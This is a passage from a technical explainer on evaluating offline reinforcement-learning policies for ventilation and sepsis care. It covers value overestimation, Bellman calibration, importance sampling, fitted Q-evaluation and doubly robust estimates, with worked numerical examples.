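This caution is sensible when choosing a treatment, but it means that a CQL value is not a survival prediction, because a rare treatment gets a low value whether or not it is harmful.

In addition to using the penalty, Yousuf and colleagues restricted the policy to combinations of ventilator settings that appeared in the records. Their six settings allowed 26,880 combinations, of which 1,870 appeared. They reasoned that an algorithm might overestimate the value of an unseen combination and recommend it despite the penalty. However, a combination that appears in the records may still be new for a particular kind of patient.

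### Overestimation in ventilator studies

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong et al., 2022) compared DDQN with DeepVent, a system based on CQL. It used the first 72 hours of ventilation from MIMIC-III, in four-hour steps. The policies set the volume of each breath, the oxygen concentration and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out. The reward was +1 if the patient survived to 90 days and −1 if the patient died. DeepVent's training also included smaller rewards based on changes in a severity score, but the evaluation left these out, so no return could exceed 1.

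DDQN's average estimate of its policy's value at the start of ventilation was above 1, which is impossibly high. The average was higher still among outlier patients, the roughly one quarter of all patients who had at least one initial measurement in the top or bottom 1%. DeepVent's average estimate stayed below 1 and was almost the same in both groups.

DDQN also made worse recommendations by clinical standards. It often recommended breaths of more than 15 ml per kilogram of ideal body weight, although the usual range is 4 to 8. DeepVent mostly stayed between 2.5 and 7.5. Kondrup and colleagues suggest that overestimation may have caused DDQN's unsafe choices. This is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it.

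Kondrup and colleagues obtained the impossible averages with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which fits a model of the returns that a given policy would earn, separate from DDQN's own value network. The averages were probably impossible because DDQN recommended settings rarely seen in the records, so FQE had to extrapolate. Maximisation within FQE cannot explain them, because FQE does not search for the highest value. An evaluation method can therefore overestimate a policy for some of the same reasons as the algorithm that learned the policy. Yousuf and colleagues had a similar problem when they converted ranges of settings back into exact ones. For most conversion methods, FQE either greatly overestimated the values or did not converge.

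Later ventilator studies repeated the test with the same limit of 1. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024) and *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both found again that DDQN exceeded the limit and CQL did not. Yu, Liu and colleagues then tested the policies on 98 digital twins, which are computer simulations of patients' hearts and lungs, and recorded how often each policy kept blood gases and airway pressure within safety limits. Their own method, T-CQL, accounts for the patient's recent history and applies a stronger penalty where the model is less certain. BCQ is an algorithm that stays close to recorded actions.

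| Policy | Estimated value (FQE) | Safety limits met in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

DDQN, the only algorithm that failed the range test, also did worst in simulation, meeting the safety limits only 22.5% of the time. DeepVent passed the range test and had a much higher estimated value than the clinicians, but it met the limits less often than they did. This does not prove that its estimated value was wrong, because the values mainly reflect survival and the simulation measured short-term safety. The simulation is also only a model of patients. Even so, a hospital should not treat an estimated value within the possible range as evidence that a policy is safe.

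### Why consistent values can still be wrong

Values that pass the range test may still be inconsistent with each other. Developers can check for this by comparing each value with its Bellman target. The average difference is called the Bellman error, and it would be zero everywhere if all the values were correct. However, a small Bellman error does not guarantee that the values are accurate.

If all patients stay for 13 steps and have a 70% chance of survival throughout, the correct value at every step is 0.70 with no discounting. A model that gives 0.90 at every step has zero Bellman error for the first 12 steps, because both the value and its target are 0.90. The target includes the real outcomes only at the last step, where they average 0.70 and the error is 0.20. The Bellman error averaged over the stay is about 0.015, although every value is too high by 0.20.

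Without discounting, the value estimates for every step before the end of a stay can be wrong by the same amount and still satisfy all the Bellman equations except those for steps in which a stay can end. If the final steps are missing from the data, perhaps because patients moved to another hospital, the error can't be detected from the remaining steps.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that discounting makes the Bellman error only slightly better at detecting inaccurate values. If γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every correct value produces a Bellman error of 1 − γ, or 0.01. Errors that are randomly +1 or −1 produce an average Bellman error of about 1, a hundred times larger, although the value errors are the same size. They calculate that, with the same γ, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5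 to 100.

Missing treatments can also hide errors in the value estimates. Suppose a patient moves to a state where the learned policy recommends a dose that no doctor gave there. The target for the earlier step includes the value of that dose, which no record constrains. The model can assign it any value and adjust the earlier value to match, so the equation holds exactly for every recorded step even though the values are wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that infinitely many such solutions exist when relevant steps are missing.

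They also found the problem in experiments on standard simulated tasks, where the true values are known. Models trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had smaller Bellman errors than models trained with FQE, but larger value errors. This happened even when the data came from the policy being evaluated, and it was worse when the data came from a different policy, as is the case for any new treatment policy.

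### How discounting changes the scale

A correct value estimate can still mislead a reader, because discounting can make it lower than the probability of survival. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, certain survival 20 steps away has a value of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. An 82% chance of survival has the same value if the patient's stay is about to end. A doctor who read 0.82 as a survival probability would be right about the second patient but 18 percentage points too low for the first.

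Discounting also lowers the highest possible value. A 72-hour stay in DeepVent's data has 18 steps, so the outcome comes 17 steps after the first. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the highest possible initial value for such a patient is 0.84. An estimate of 0.95 would therefore be impossible, but a range test with a limit of 1 would miss it.

Kondrup and colleagues trained DeepVent with a discount factor of 0.75, the best setting in their search. At that rate, an outcome 17 steps away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate reward. For patients ventilated for the full 72 hours, early decisions must therefore have depended almost entirely on short-term changes in the severity score, although the stated aim was long-term survival. Yousuf and colleagues note that distant rewards make the estimates noisier when data are sparse, which is a statistical reason to choose a lower discount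 factor.

Kondrup and colleagues reported average initial values of 0.502 for the physicians and 0.743 for DeepVent. These are too high for stays of several days at a discount factor of 0.75, so the evaluation probably used a factor closer to 1. If the factor was 0.99 and every stay lasted 72 hours, the averages would correspond to survival rates of about 80% and 94%. A drop in mortality from 20% to 6% is hard to believe, but both average values are well within the possible range.

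Developers who want to interpret a value estimate as a survival probability should compute it with a reward of 1 for survival, 0 for death and no discounting, even if they trained the policy with a different reward or discount factor. Otherwise, they need to compare the estimate with discounted returns, not survival rates.

### Bellman calibration

Researchers can check whether value estimates for the clinicians' policy are calibrated by comparing them with the returns of held-out patients, but no such returns exist for a learned policy.

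In December 2025, van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a test that needs only single steps from the records. It groups patients by predicted value, but compares the prediction with the average Bellman target instead of the final return. A value model v is Bellman calibrated for a policy π if:

v(S) = E_π [ R + γ v(S′) | v(S) ]

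Here S is the patient's state, R is the next reward and S′ is the next state. E_π means the average if treatment follows policy π, and the vertical bar restricts that average to states with the same predicted value. The ordinary Bellman equation must hold for every state, which is very hard to check when a state consists of forty measurements. Bellman calibration only requires the equation to hold on average among states with the same prediction.

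For example, take 100 patients with a predicted value of 0.80, and suppose for now that the policy under test is the clinicians' own. There is no discounting, and survival earns 1. These invented figures show what happened in the next step:

| Next step | Patients | Bellman target |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 5 | 0 |
| Stay ended with the patient alive | 15 | 1 |
| Remained in the 0.80 group | 40 | 0.80 |
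| Moved to a group with a value of 0.675 | 40 | 0.675 |

The average target is (15 + 32 + 27) / 100, or 0.74. The prediction of 0.80 is therefore 0.06 too high by this test.

To summarise the whole model in one number, van der Laan and Kallus square the gap in each group and average the squares over all patients:

Cal²(v) = E [ ( average target in the group − v(S) )² ]

The squared gap for this group is 0.0036. If the group contains a fifth of all patients and the other groups have no gap, the squared calibration error is 0.2 × 0.0036, or 0.00072. Its square root is about 0.027, which is on the same scale as the values.

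Chance variation makes this number too large in small groups, because squaring makes all chance errors positive. With ten patients in the example group, chance would add about 0.004 to the squared gap, more than its real value of 0.0036. To avoid this, van der Laan and Kallus multiply each patient's gap by the gap estimated from other patients. Chance errors in separate sets of patients are unrelated, so their product averages to zero, and a real gap remains.

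### Testing a policy that doctors did not follow

For a learned policy, the targets have to show what would follow the recommended treatment, which many patients did not receive. Van der Laan and Kallus estimate them with a doubly robust formula:

Ŷ = Σ π(a | S) q̂(S, a) + ŵ × [ R + γ v(S′) − q̂(S, A) ]

The model q̂ predicts the average target after each treatment, and the sum averages its predictions over the treatments the learned policy would choose. The square brackets contain the model's error for the treatment A that the patient received. The importance weight ŵ is the probability of that treatment under the learned policy divided by its probability under the clinicians' policy.

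Suppose the learned policy gives a vasopressor to every patient in the 0.80 group, though doctors gave one to only a quarter of them. The model predicts an average target of 0.78 after a vasopressor, but the true average is 0.74.

- Patients who did not receive a vasopressor have a weight of 0, so their estimated target is the model's prediction, 0.78.
- Patients who received one have a weight of 1/0.25, or 4. Their average estimated target is 0.78 + 4 × (0.74 − 0.78), or 0.62.

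The average over the whole group is 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.74, so weighting the patients has corrected the model's error.

The method is called doubly robust because the average is right if either the model or the weights are right. If both are slightly wrong, the error in the average depends on the product of their errors. For example, if researchers used a weight of 3 instead of 4, the average would be 0.75, only 0.01 too high.

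Each weight covers one decision, so the weights do not multiply over the whole stay, but they can still become very large. If doctors gave the recommended treatment to 2% of similar patients, each of those patients would have a weight of 50, and a few unusual outcomes could determine the result. In their simulated experiments, van der Laan and Kallus capped the weights at 20. Capping makes the estimates more stable, but the capped weights are no longer correct, so the estimates depend more on the model.

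### Recalibrating a value model

If a group's predictions are too high, replacing them with the average target removes only part of the error when some patients remain in the group at the next step, because those patients' targets include the old prediction. In the example, 40 of the 100 patients remain, so lowering the prediction from 0.80 to the average target of 0.74 also lowers the average target, to 0.716. Another correction lowers it to 0.706, and it eventually settles at 0.70. The first gap of 0.06 therefore understated the full error of 0.10, assuming that the other group's value of 0.675 is correct.

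Van der Laan and Kallus call the general procedure Iterated Bellman Calibration. It uses records that played no part in training the value model:

1. Start with the original prediction for each recorded state.
2. Calculate the Bellman target for each step, using the current values and, for a new policy, the doubly robust formula.
3. Fit a curve that predicts these targets from the original prediction alone.
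4. Replace the current values with those on the curve.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values stop changing.

The histogram version divides the original predictions into groups and gives each group its average target, as in the example. The researchers must choose the number of groups. Using too few discards useful differences between patients, while using too many makes each average depend heavily on chance. Based on the paper's theory, a reasonable number is roughly the cube root of the number of recorded steps, or about 20 groups for 8,000 steps.

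The isotonic version chooses the groups automatically by requiring the corrected value never to fall as the original prediction rises. If four groups of equal size had average targets of 0.60, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.85, it would merge the middle two and give both a value of 0.71. Because the merged groups can change at every repetition, van der Laan and Kallus could not extend their guarantee on value error to this version. They recommend a hybrid that uses the isotonic method once to choose the groups, then applies the histogram method with those groups fixed.

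Both versions fit a curve to a single number, so they need far less data than retraining the value model. The theory treats the recorded steps as independent, but one patient in intensive care may contribute dozens of closely related steps. Eight thousand steps from 200 patients therefore contain much less information than 8,000 independent steps would. For the same reason, researchers should keep all of a patient's steps on the same side of any split between training and calibration data.

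Recalibrating Q values with an increasing function leaves the order of the treatments unchanged, apart from ties. The system would usually recommend the same treatment as before, with a more accurate estimate of its value, so this recalibration cannot correct a policy that ranks the wrong treatment highest.

### How calibration relates to accuracy

Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound that relates calibration to the error in the values themselves:

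value error ≤ [ √C / (1 − γ) ] × [ calibration error + lost information ]

The value error is the root mean square difference between the predictions and the true values. Lost information is the error that remains after the best possible correction based only on the original prediction. Suppose a model predicts 0.70 for two equally large groups of patients whose true values are 0.90 and 0.50. The average is right, so there may be no calibration error, but every prediction is wrong by 0.20. Recalibration cannot separate the two groups because both have the same prediction.

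C measures how much the states reached in later steps differ from those in the calibration data. It is 1 if the distribution of states stays the same, and it grows if patients under the new policy would often reach states that are rare in the records.

The bound helps identify sources of error, but it is too loose to certify a clinical model. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the calibration error of 0.027 from the earlier example would allow a value error of 2.7, even though the scale runs only from 0 to 1. The bound does not apply without discounting.

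The paper's experiments used no patient data. Most used artificial data designed to produce particular faults, and the researchers could calculate the true values. When they stopped training too early, recalibration reduced the mean squared value error by about 20%. In another test, the rewards changed after training on 2,000 older samples, and recalibration with 100 recent samples reduced the error by about 37%.

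The remaining test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. With a reasonably well-trained value model, the hybrid method reduced calibration error by more than 20%, but estimates of the policies' overall values hardly changed. The linear and purely isotonic methods could make calibration worse. Recalibration therefore seems most useful for a model that ranks states well but gives values on the wrong scale. It is unknown whether this is the main fault in hospital value models.

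### Errors that calibration cannot detect

Van der Laan and Kallus call Bellman calibration "necessary but weak". Correct values always satisfy it, but very poor ones can too, because errors of opposite sign cancel within a group. A model that gave every patient the same suitably chosen value would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing a treatment. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the values separate high-risk from low-risk patients, as they do with the mortality plots.

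Errors in the estimated value of a treatment can also cancel out. If a model overestimates the value of vasopressors by 0.10 in half of a group and underestimates it by 0.10 in the other half, the average estimate for the group is correct, but the model may recommend the wrong treatment for many patients in the group. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test for each treatment and severity band, although the groups soon become small.

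For a new policy, the test also needs enough patients who received the recommended treatments. If no similar patient did, the doubly robust target is just the model's prediction, and the test compares one model with another. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest that when coverage is poor, researchers should calibrate Q for the treatments patients did receive. This removes the need for weights on the current decision, but the target still includes the values of the treatments the policy would choose next, and the records may not contain those treatments. This approach also tests the values of recorded decisions rather than the overall value of the new policy.

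More patients would not solve the problem of hidden selection. In the invented hospital from the earlier sections, the learned policy's value of 0.72 for severe patients equals the average target in the records. Even if hidden selection meant that only 58.5% of these patients would survive under the policy, the calibration error would be zero and recalibration would leave the value at 0.72.

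## Estimating outcomes under a policy that was never used

Before adopting a learned policy, a hospital would want to know how many patients would survive if doctors followed it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the records of patients whose doctors were not following the policy. Some methods give more weight to patients who happened to receive the recommended treatments, some model what those treatments would have done, and some combine the two. All of them rely on assumptions that researchers can only partly check against the records, and their estimates often differ.

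### Comparing patients whose care matched the policy

The simplest method compares patients whose care matched the recommendations with patients whose care did not. It needs no value model and is easy to explain to clinicians. But it is valid only if both groups had the same prospects to begin with, and often one group was more severely ill, as in the dose-difference plots.

VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, is a recent example. Lee and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. They developed the system on 3,002 adults, then tested it on the records of 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. In a comparison weighted to adjust for recorded differences between patients, those whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo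 Clinic. Azra Bihorac discusses the system in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

Nobody had assigned these patients to follow VentPilot's advice. Bihorac, whose own group works on similar methods, points out that doctors' choices may match an algorithm's more often when a patient's course is easier to manage. Doctors may also have chosen a setting because of a change that the data captured poorly. Lee and colleagues' separate FQE analysis also favoured VentPilot, but its result is on the study's reward scale and is not the source of the figures in days.

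Another way to adjust for recorded differences is to regress the outcome on disagreement with the policy:

log odds of death = b₀ + b₁ × disagreement + b₂ × severity

Disagreement might be measured as the share of decisions in which the doctor departed from the policy's recommendation. A positive b₁ means that, among equally ill patients, those whose care departed further from the policy died more often.

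Severity is hard to adjust for because it changes during the stay, partly because of treatment. If a vasopressor on the first day makes a patient less ill on the second, adjusting for severity on the second day hides some of the drug's benefit. Adjusting only for severity at admission avoids this, but it ignores the reasons for the doctors' later decisions.

Matching whole stays also creates a bias, even if the records contain everything relevant. Suppose 1,000 severe patients enter the invented hospital from the earlier sections. The learned policy gives a vasopressor to severe patients and fluids to moderate ones. Doctors give a vasopressor to 250 of the 1,000 patients, of whom 50 die and 200 become moderate. Of those 200, 160 receive fluids, and 144 of the 160 survive.

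The fully matched patients are the 50 who died after one decision and the 160 who received both recommended treatments. Of these 210 patients, 144 (68.6%) survived, although the policy's true value in this model is 72%. Early deaths are overrepresented because a patient who died after one decision had only one treatment that could depart from the policy.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects this bias by making each matched patient stand for similar patients who received other treatments. A patient's weight is the product of the importance weights for all the decisions in the stay:

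w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Here π is the probability of the recorded treatment under the learned policy, and μ is its probability under the clinicians' policy. The estimated value of the learned policy is the average of the weighted returns over all n patients:

V = (1/n) Σ w G

In the invented hospital, doctors gave a vasopressor to 25% of severe patients, so a patient who died after receiving one has a weight of 1/0.25, or 4. Doctors gave fluids to 80% of moderate patients, so a patient who received both recommended treatments has a weight of 4 × 1/0.8, or 5. The 144 survivors therefore count as 144 × 5, or 720, and 720/1,000 gives the correct value of 0.72.

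The method is right on average if three assumptions hold. First, doctors must sometimes have given each kind of patient every treatment the policy could recommend for them. Second, the recorded state must include everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Third, the probabilities in μ must be correct. If doctors had chosen stronger patients for the vasopressor and the recorded state didn't show that strength, importance sampling would still give 0.72, even though only 58.5% of severe patients would survive under the policy.

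### A five-patient example

An estimator that is right on average is little help when a few patients have most of the weight. In this example, the reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies.

| Patient | Weight | Outcome | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Survived | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | Died | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | Survived | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Died | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | Survived | 0 |

Three of the five patients survived, so observed survival is 0.60. The importance sampling estimate is 5/5, or 1.0, even though patient 4 received the recommended treatment and died. If patient 4 had survived, the estimate would have been 1.2, which is impossible for a survival rate. The estimate can exceed 1 because these five patients' weights average 1.2, whereas correct weights would average 1 over a very large number of patients.

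Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ w G / Σ w

The estimate is now 5/6, or 0.83. A WIS estimate cannot fall outside the range of the observed returns, but it is biased in small samples. With only one patient, for example, it equals that patient's return whatever the weight, so it measures the result of the treatment the doctor gave.

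The effective sample size shows how unevenly the weights are distributed:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the effective sample size is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1), or 2, so the estimate is about as precise as one from two equally weighted patients. If patient 1 had died, the weighted estimate would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.17.

The effective sample size also gives a rough margin of error. At a survival rate of 80%, an effective sample of 50 patients has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points requires an effective sample of about 680. Since a good treatment policy might change survival by only a few points, detecting the change requires an effective sample of hundreds of patients.

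### Why the weights collapse over long stays

Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they recommend exactly one action in each state. A patient who receives any other action, even once, has a weight of zero. If doctors follow the recommendation 80% of the time, about 5% of 13-step stays match the policy at every step. If they follow it half the time, about one stay in 8,000 matches, and that stay has a weight of about 8,000.

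Gottesman and colleagues found this collapse in their sepsis data. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. They called this number the effective sample size, but the formula above gives a lower number unless all 25 weights are equal. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients.

Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy much closer to the doctors' own, which always chose the doctors' most common action in each state. It did only somewhat better, as only 167 patients received treatment that matched it throughout. The unweighted estimates for their learned policy were wrong by many orders of magnitude, although the scale runs only from −100 to +100.

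Weighted estimates were more realistic, but a policy of never treating appeared to outperform all the others, including the doctors'. Only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors had non-zero weights under that policy, and they were less ill than the rest. The state should in principle account for their lower risk, but the few matching stays did not represent the whole cohort.

Per-decision importance sampling reduces the problem by weighting each reward only by the decisions made up to that point. This helps when there are useful rewards during the stay, such as blood sugar readings in diabetes. It helps much less in sepsis studies that give a single reward for survival at the end, because the weight on that reward includes every decision.

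### Making the weights less extreme

The benefit of capping the weights depends on where researchers apply the cap. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis study, caps the ratio for each decision at 10 before multiplying, so a weight can still reach 1,000 after three decisions. Its formula also divides by the sum of the weights across all patients and steps, so the result is the average improvement in SOFA score per step, not the benefit over a whole stay.

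Evaluating a policy that allows several treatments in each state avoids many of the zero weights. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this partly because a doctor could then choose among the suggestions. Pei and colleagues went further when they evaluated their policies at a Beijing hospital, by mixing each policy with the clinicians' policy:

π_mixed = μ + λ (π − μ)

The mixture is the clinicians' policy at λ = 0 and the learned policy at λ = 1. If the learned policy always gives a dose that doctors give to 2% of similar patients, the ratio is 50. With λ = 0.2, the mixed policy gives that dose with probability 21.6%, and the ratio falls to about 11. Pei and colleagues chose the largest λ that kept an adequate effective sample size at every step and gave no patient too large a share of the weight. The resulting estimate is more reliable, but it describes a policy that follows the recommendations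 only part of the time.

Studying a simpler decision can also help. The OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, considered when to start vasopressin, but not how to adjust its dose, in adults with septic shock who were already receiving noradrenaline, another vasopressor. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, the researchers trained the model on 3,608 of 14,453 patients, leaving 10,845 for testing. A policy that only decides when to start a drug has no more choices to match once a patient is receiving it. But a patient who starts at an unusual time can still have a large weight, and doctors' reasons for starting early may still affect survival.

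### Calibrating the model of clinicians' choices

Medical records do not contain the probability that a doctor would choose each treatment, so researchers have to estimate μ. A model that usually predicts the treatment the doctor chose may still produce very poor weights. Suppose doctors choose a certain dose half of the time, but the model puts the probability at 44%. Each ratio is then about 14% too high, and after 13 such decisions the weight is more than five times its correct value.

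In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018), Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues first measured this effect in a simulated navigation task where they knew the true probabilities. An average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could produce an error of more than 50% in the policy's estimated value.

They then compared several models of doctors' choices on sepsis records, using the usual 25 actions. Their measure was the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. A nearest-neighbour model, which finds similar past patients and counts the treatments they received, had smaller errors than a neural network at every level of severity:

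| SOFA score | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.213 | 0.129 |
| 5–9 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| 10–13 | 0.399 | 0.210 |
| 14–23 | 0.426 | 0.199 |

Both models did worse for severely ill patients, for whom there was less data, and the neural network was sometimes confidently wrong. However, the comparison may favour the nearest-neighbour model, because Raghu and colleagues also used nearest neighbours from held-out data to estimate the correct probabilities.

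They therefore ran a second test. They divided the patients into two groups and treated the doctors' behaviour in the first group as a new policy. They estimated its value from the second group, then compared the estimate with the first group's observed returns. When they divided the patients at random, the mean squared error of a weighted estimate was 2.48 with nearest neighbours and 4.04 with the neural network. When they tried a harder division, in which one group contained only patients who had never received vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65 respectively.

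Patients who never need vasopressors are usually less ill, so their average return in the harder test partly reflects their better prospects. Even a perfect estimate of the policy's value for all patients might not match that return. However, the nearest-neighbour model also did better in the random division, which does not have this problem.

Developers can check calibration by grouping recorded decisions by their predicted probability. When the model gave a treatment a 20% probability, doctors should have chosen it about 20% of the time. Developers should repeat this check for the sickest patients, since a model can be well calibrated overall but not for them. The check cannot detect unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment. For example, a model may correctly predict that half of a group of patients will receive a vasopressor without any information on why doctors chose those patients.

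### Fitted Q-evaluation

FQE avoids multiplying weights by predicting the results of the learned policy one step at a time. It starts with arbitrary Q values and repeatedly fits new ones to this target:

r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The sum averages the current Q values in the next state over the treatments that the learned policy would choose there. When the values stop changing, the policy's overall value is the average over the patients' first recorded states:

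V = (1/n) Σ Σ π(a | s₀) Q(s₀, a)

The outer sum is over patients and the inner sum is over treatments. In the invented hospital, the first round of fitting gives the correct value of 0.90 for moderate patients who receive fluids. The second round uses this value for severe patients who receive a vasopressor. Of these patients, 80% become moderate, so the second round gives 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72.

FQE can learn from a patient whose treatment matched the policy only once. If a severely ill patient receives a vasopressor and then improves, FQE can use that record to estimate the drug's value even if the doctor later departs from the policy. It therefore makes much better use of long stays than importance sampling does. But it assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that the fitted model is accurate for the treatments the policy recommends.

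When the treatments a learned policy recommends are rare in the observed data, the model has to extrapolate. With importance sampling, a very low effective sample size reveals this problem, but a fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimate may look normal. Grouping measurements into time steps can cause further errors.

The confidence interval may also be misleadingly narrow. Pei and colleagues used FQE to evaluate a policy that chose among the 25 actions at random every four hours, and estimated its value at 0.395, with an interval from 0.379 to 0.411. They calculated the interval by resampling patients while keeping the fitted models fixed, so it excludes the uncertainty from fitting the models. It also cannot account for errors in extrapolating to treatments that similar patients never received.

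### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimate starts with the values from a model such as FQE and uses weighted patient outcomes to correct them. The previous section described this correction for one decision. For whole stays, a common version is:

V = average V̂(s₀) + Σ γᵗ Σ w̃ₜ [ r + γ V̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a) ]

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's estimates for the learned policy. The first sum after the average is over time steps, starting at t = 0, and the second is over patients. The square brackets contain the model's error for one recorded step. The weight w̃ₜ is calculated from all of a patient's decisions up to that step, then divided by the total weight for all patients.

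Suppose that each of the five patients in the earlier example had only one decision, and that a model predicted their survival under the learned policy as follows:

| Patient | Weight | Predicted survival | Outcome | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.90 | 1 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | Not used |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | Not used |

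The average prediction is 0.70. The weighted average error is (0.40 + 0.20 − 0.50)/6, or about 0.02, and adding this to the average prediction gives a doubly robust estimate of 0.72. Patient 1 has less influence than in the weighted estimate because the model predicted that this patient would survive. But if patient 1 had died, the weighted average error would have been −0.65 and the estimate would have fallen to 0.05.

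A doubly robust estimate is guaranteed to work if either the model or the weights are correct, but this guarantee is of little use in a sample where a few patients have most of the weight. The same hidden differences between patients can also make both the model and the weights wrong. Unlike a weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimate, a doubly robust estimate can fall outside the range of possible outcomes.

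The correction does not always make the model's estimates more accurate. When Raghu and colleagues divided their sepsis patients at random in the 2018 study, the model alone had a mean squared error of 0.177, while the doubly robust estimates had errors of about 2. In their harder test, the error was 3.87 for the model alone and 3.90 with the correction.

A doubly robust estimate can also be too favorable if its model predicts outcomes that are too good. In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors' under weighted doubly robust estimation. With a weighted method that used no model, the estimates varied more and the apparent advantage disappeared.

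### How far the estimates agree in practice

Because FQE and importance weighting tend to fail in different ways, many researchers report both. Pei and colleagues did so for R-LLMC. In this system, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight sepsis treatments, and a separate value model chooses one. They tested it on 500 held-out patients from MIMIC-III, 15.2% of whom died. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99. Their comparison included a SARSA policy, which favours treatments with high SARSA values.

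| Policy | Doubly robust | FQE | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (estimated) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Random | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| SARSA | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Language model without training on doctors' decisions | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |

The random and SARSA policies had negative doubly robust values but positive FQE values. A developer who used only FQE would conclude that SARSA was better than the clinicians, whereas doubly robust estimation put it far below them. The random policy's doubly robust value of −1.498 is impossible on this scale. The clinicians' effective sample size is 500 because every weight is 1 when a policy is compared with itself, so it is not evidence of a good model.

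R-LLMC was the only policy that beat the clinicians by both methods. Its doubly robust advantage was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But one patient had two-thirds of the total weight at the end of the stay, and the effective sample size was only 1.9. The interval comes from resampling the same 500 patients, so it cannot show what would have happened if another patient with a similar weight had died. Removing a cap on the weights barely changed the estimate (from 0.881 to 0.877), but the same few patients dominated both estimates.

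The estimates are easier to judge when roughly converted to mortality. Stays in the test data averaged 9.6 decisions, so the final reward was worth about 0.92 after discounting. If stays under R-LLMC were equally long, about 2% of patients would die according to the doubly robust estimate and about 13% according to the FQE estimate. R-LLMC does better than the doctors on both estimates, but the size of the improvement differs. Pei and colleagues caution against reading the values as changes in mortality.

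By the same conversion, the doctors' observed mortality of 15.2% corresponds to a value of about 0.64, but FQE estimated 0.567. This error of about 0.07 is more than half of the 0.12 advantage that FQE estimated for R-LLMC over the doctors.

A similar problem is visible in a sepsis study by Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*. All three of their methods favoured the learned policy:

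| Method | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| WIS | 9.18 | 8.60 |
| FQE | 18.42 | 17.76 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

The learned policy's advantage is between 0.30 and 0.66, but the WIS and FQE values for the clinicians differ by more than 9. If both methods estimate the same average return, at least one is badly wrong about the clinicians' policy, which produced the data. Researchers can find out which by averaging the clinicians' recorded returns. Until they explain this discrepancy, small differences between policies mean very little.

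Large datasets do not necessarily solve the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated learned policies for antithrombotic drugs, which prevent blood clots, in a registry of stroke patients. For one policy, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, compared with the 10% that the paper cites as a common minimum. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The percentage helps show how far a policy departs from usual care, but the precision of the estimate depends on the effective sample size itself.

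The same study required doubly robust and FQE estimates to agree within 0.02. They differed by 0.055 with the original reward and by 0.007 with a reward adjusted for confounding. Close agreement is encouraging, but the methods are not independent. The doubly robust estimate starts from a fitted value model and is corrected using patients' outcomes, but capping the weights limits that correction. If that model and FQE have the same error, both estimates may be wrong in the same way.

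Suppose a weighted estimate put a learned policy's value at 51 and FQE put it at 47, compared with 38 for the clinicians. The two estimates would differ by much less than the apparent gain. If the effective sample size were 50, the evidence would be stronger than an estimate that depends on two patients, but the sample would still be small for a treatment decision. Both methods would also be misleading if the records omitted an important reason for the clinicians' choices.

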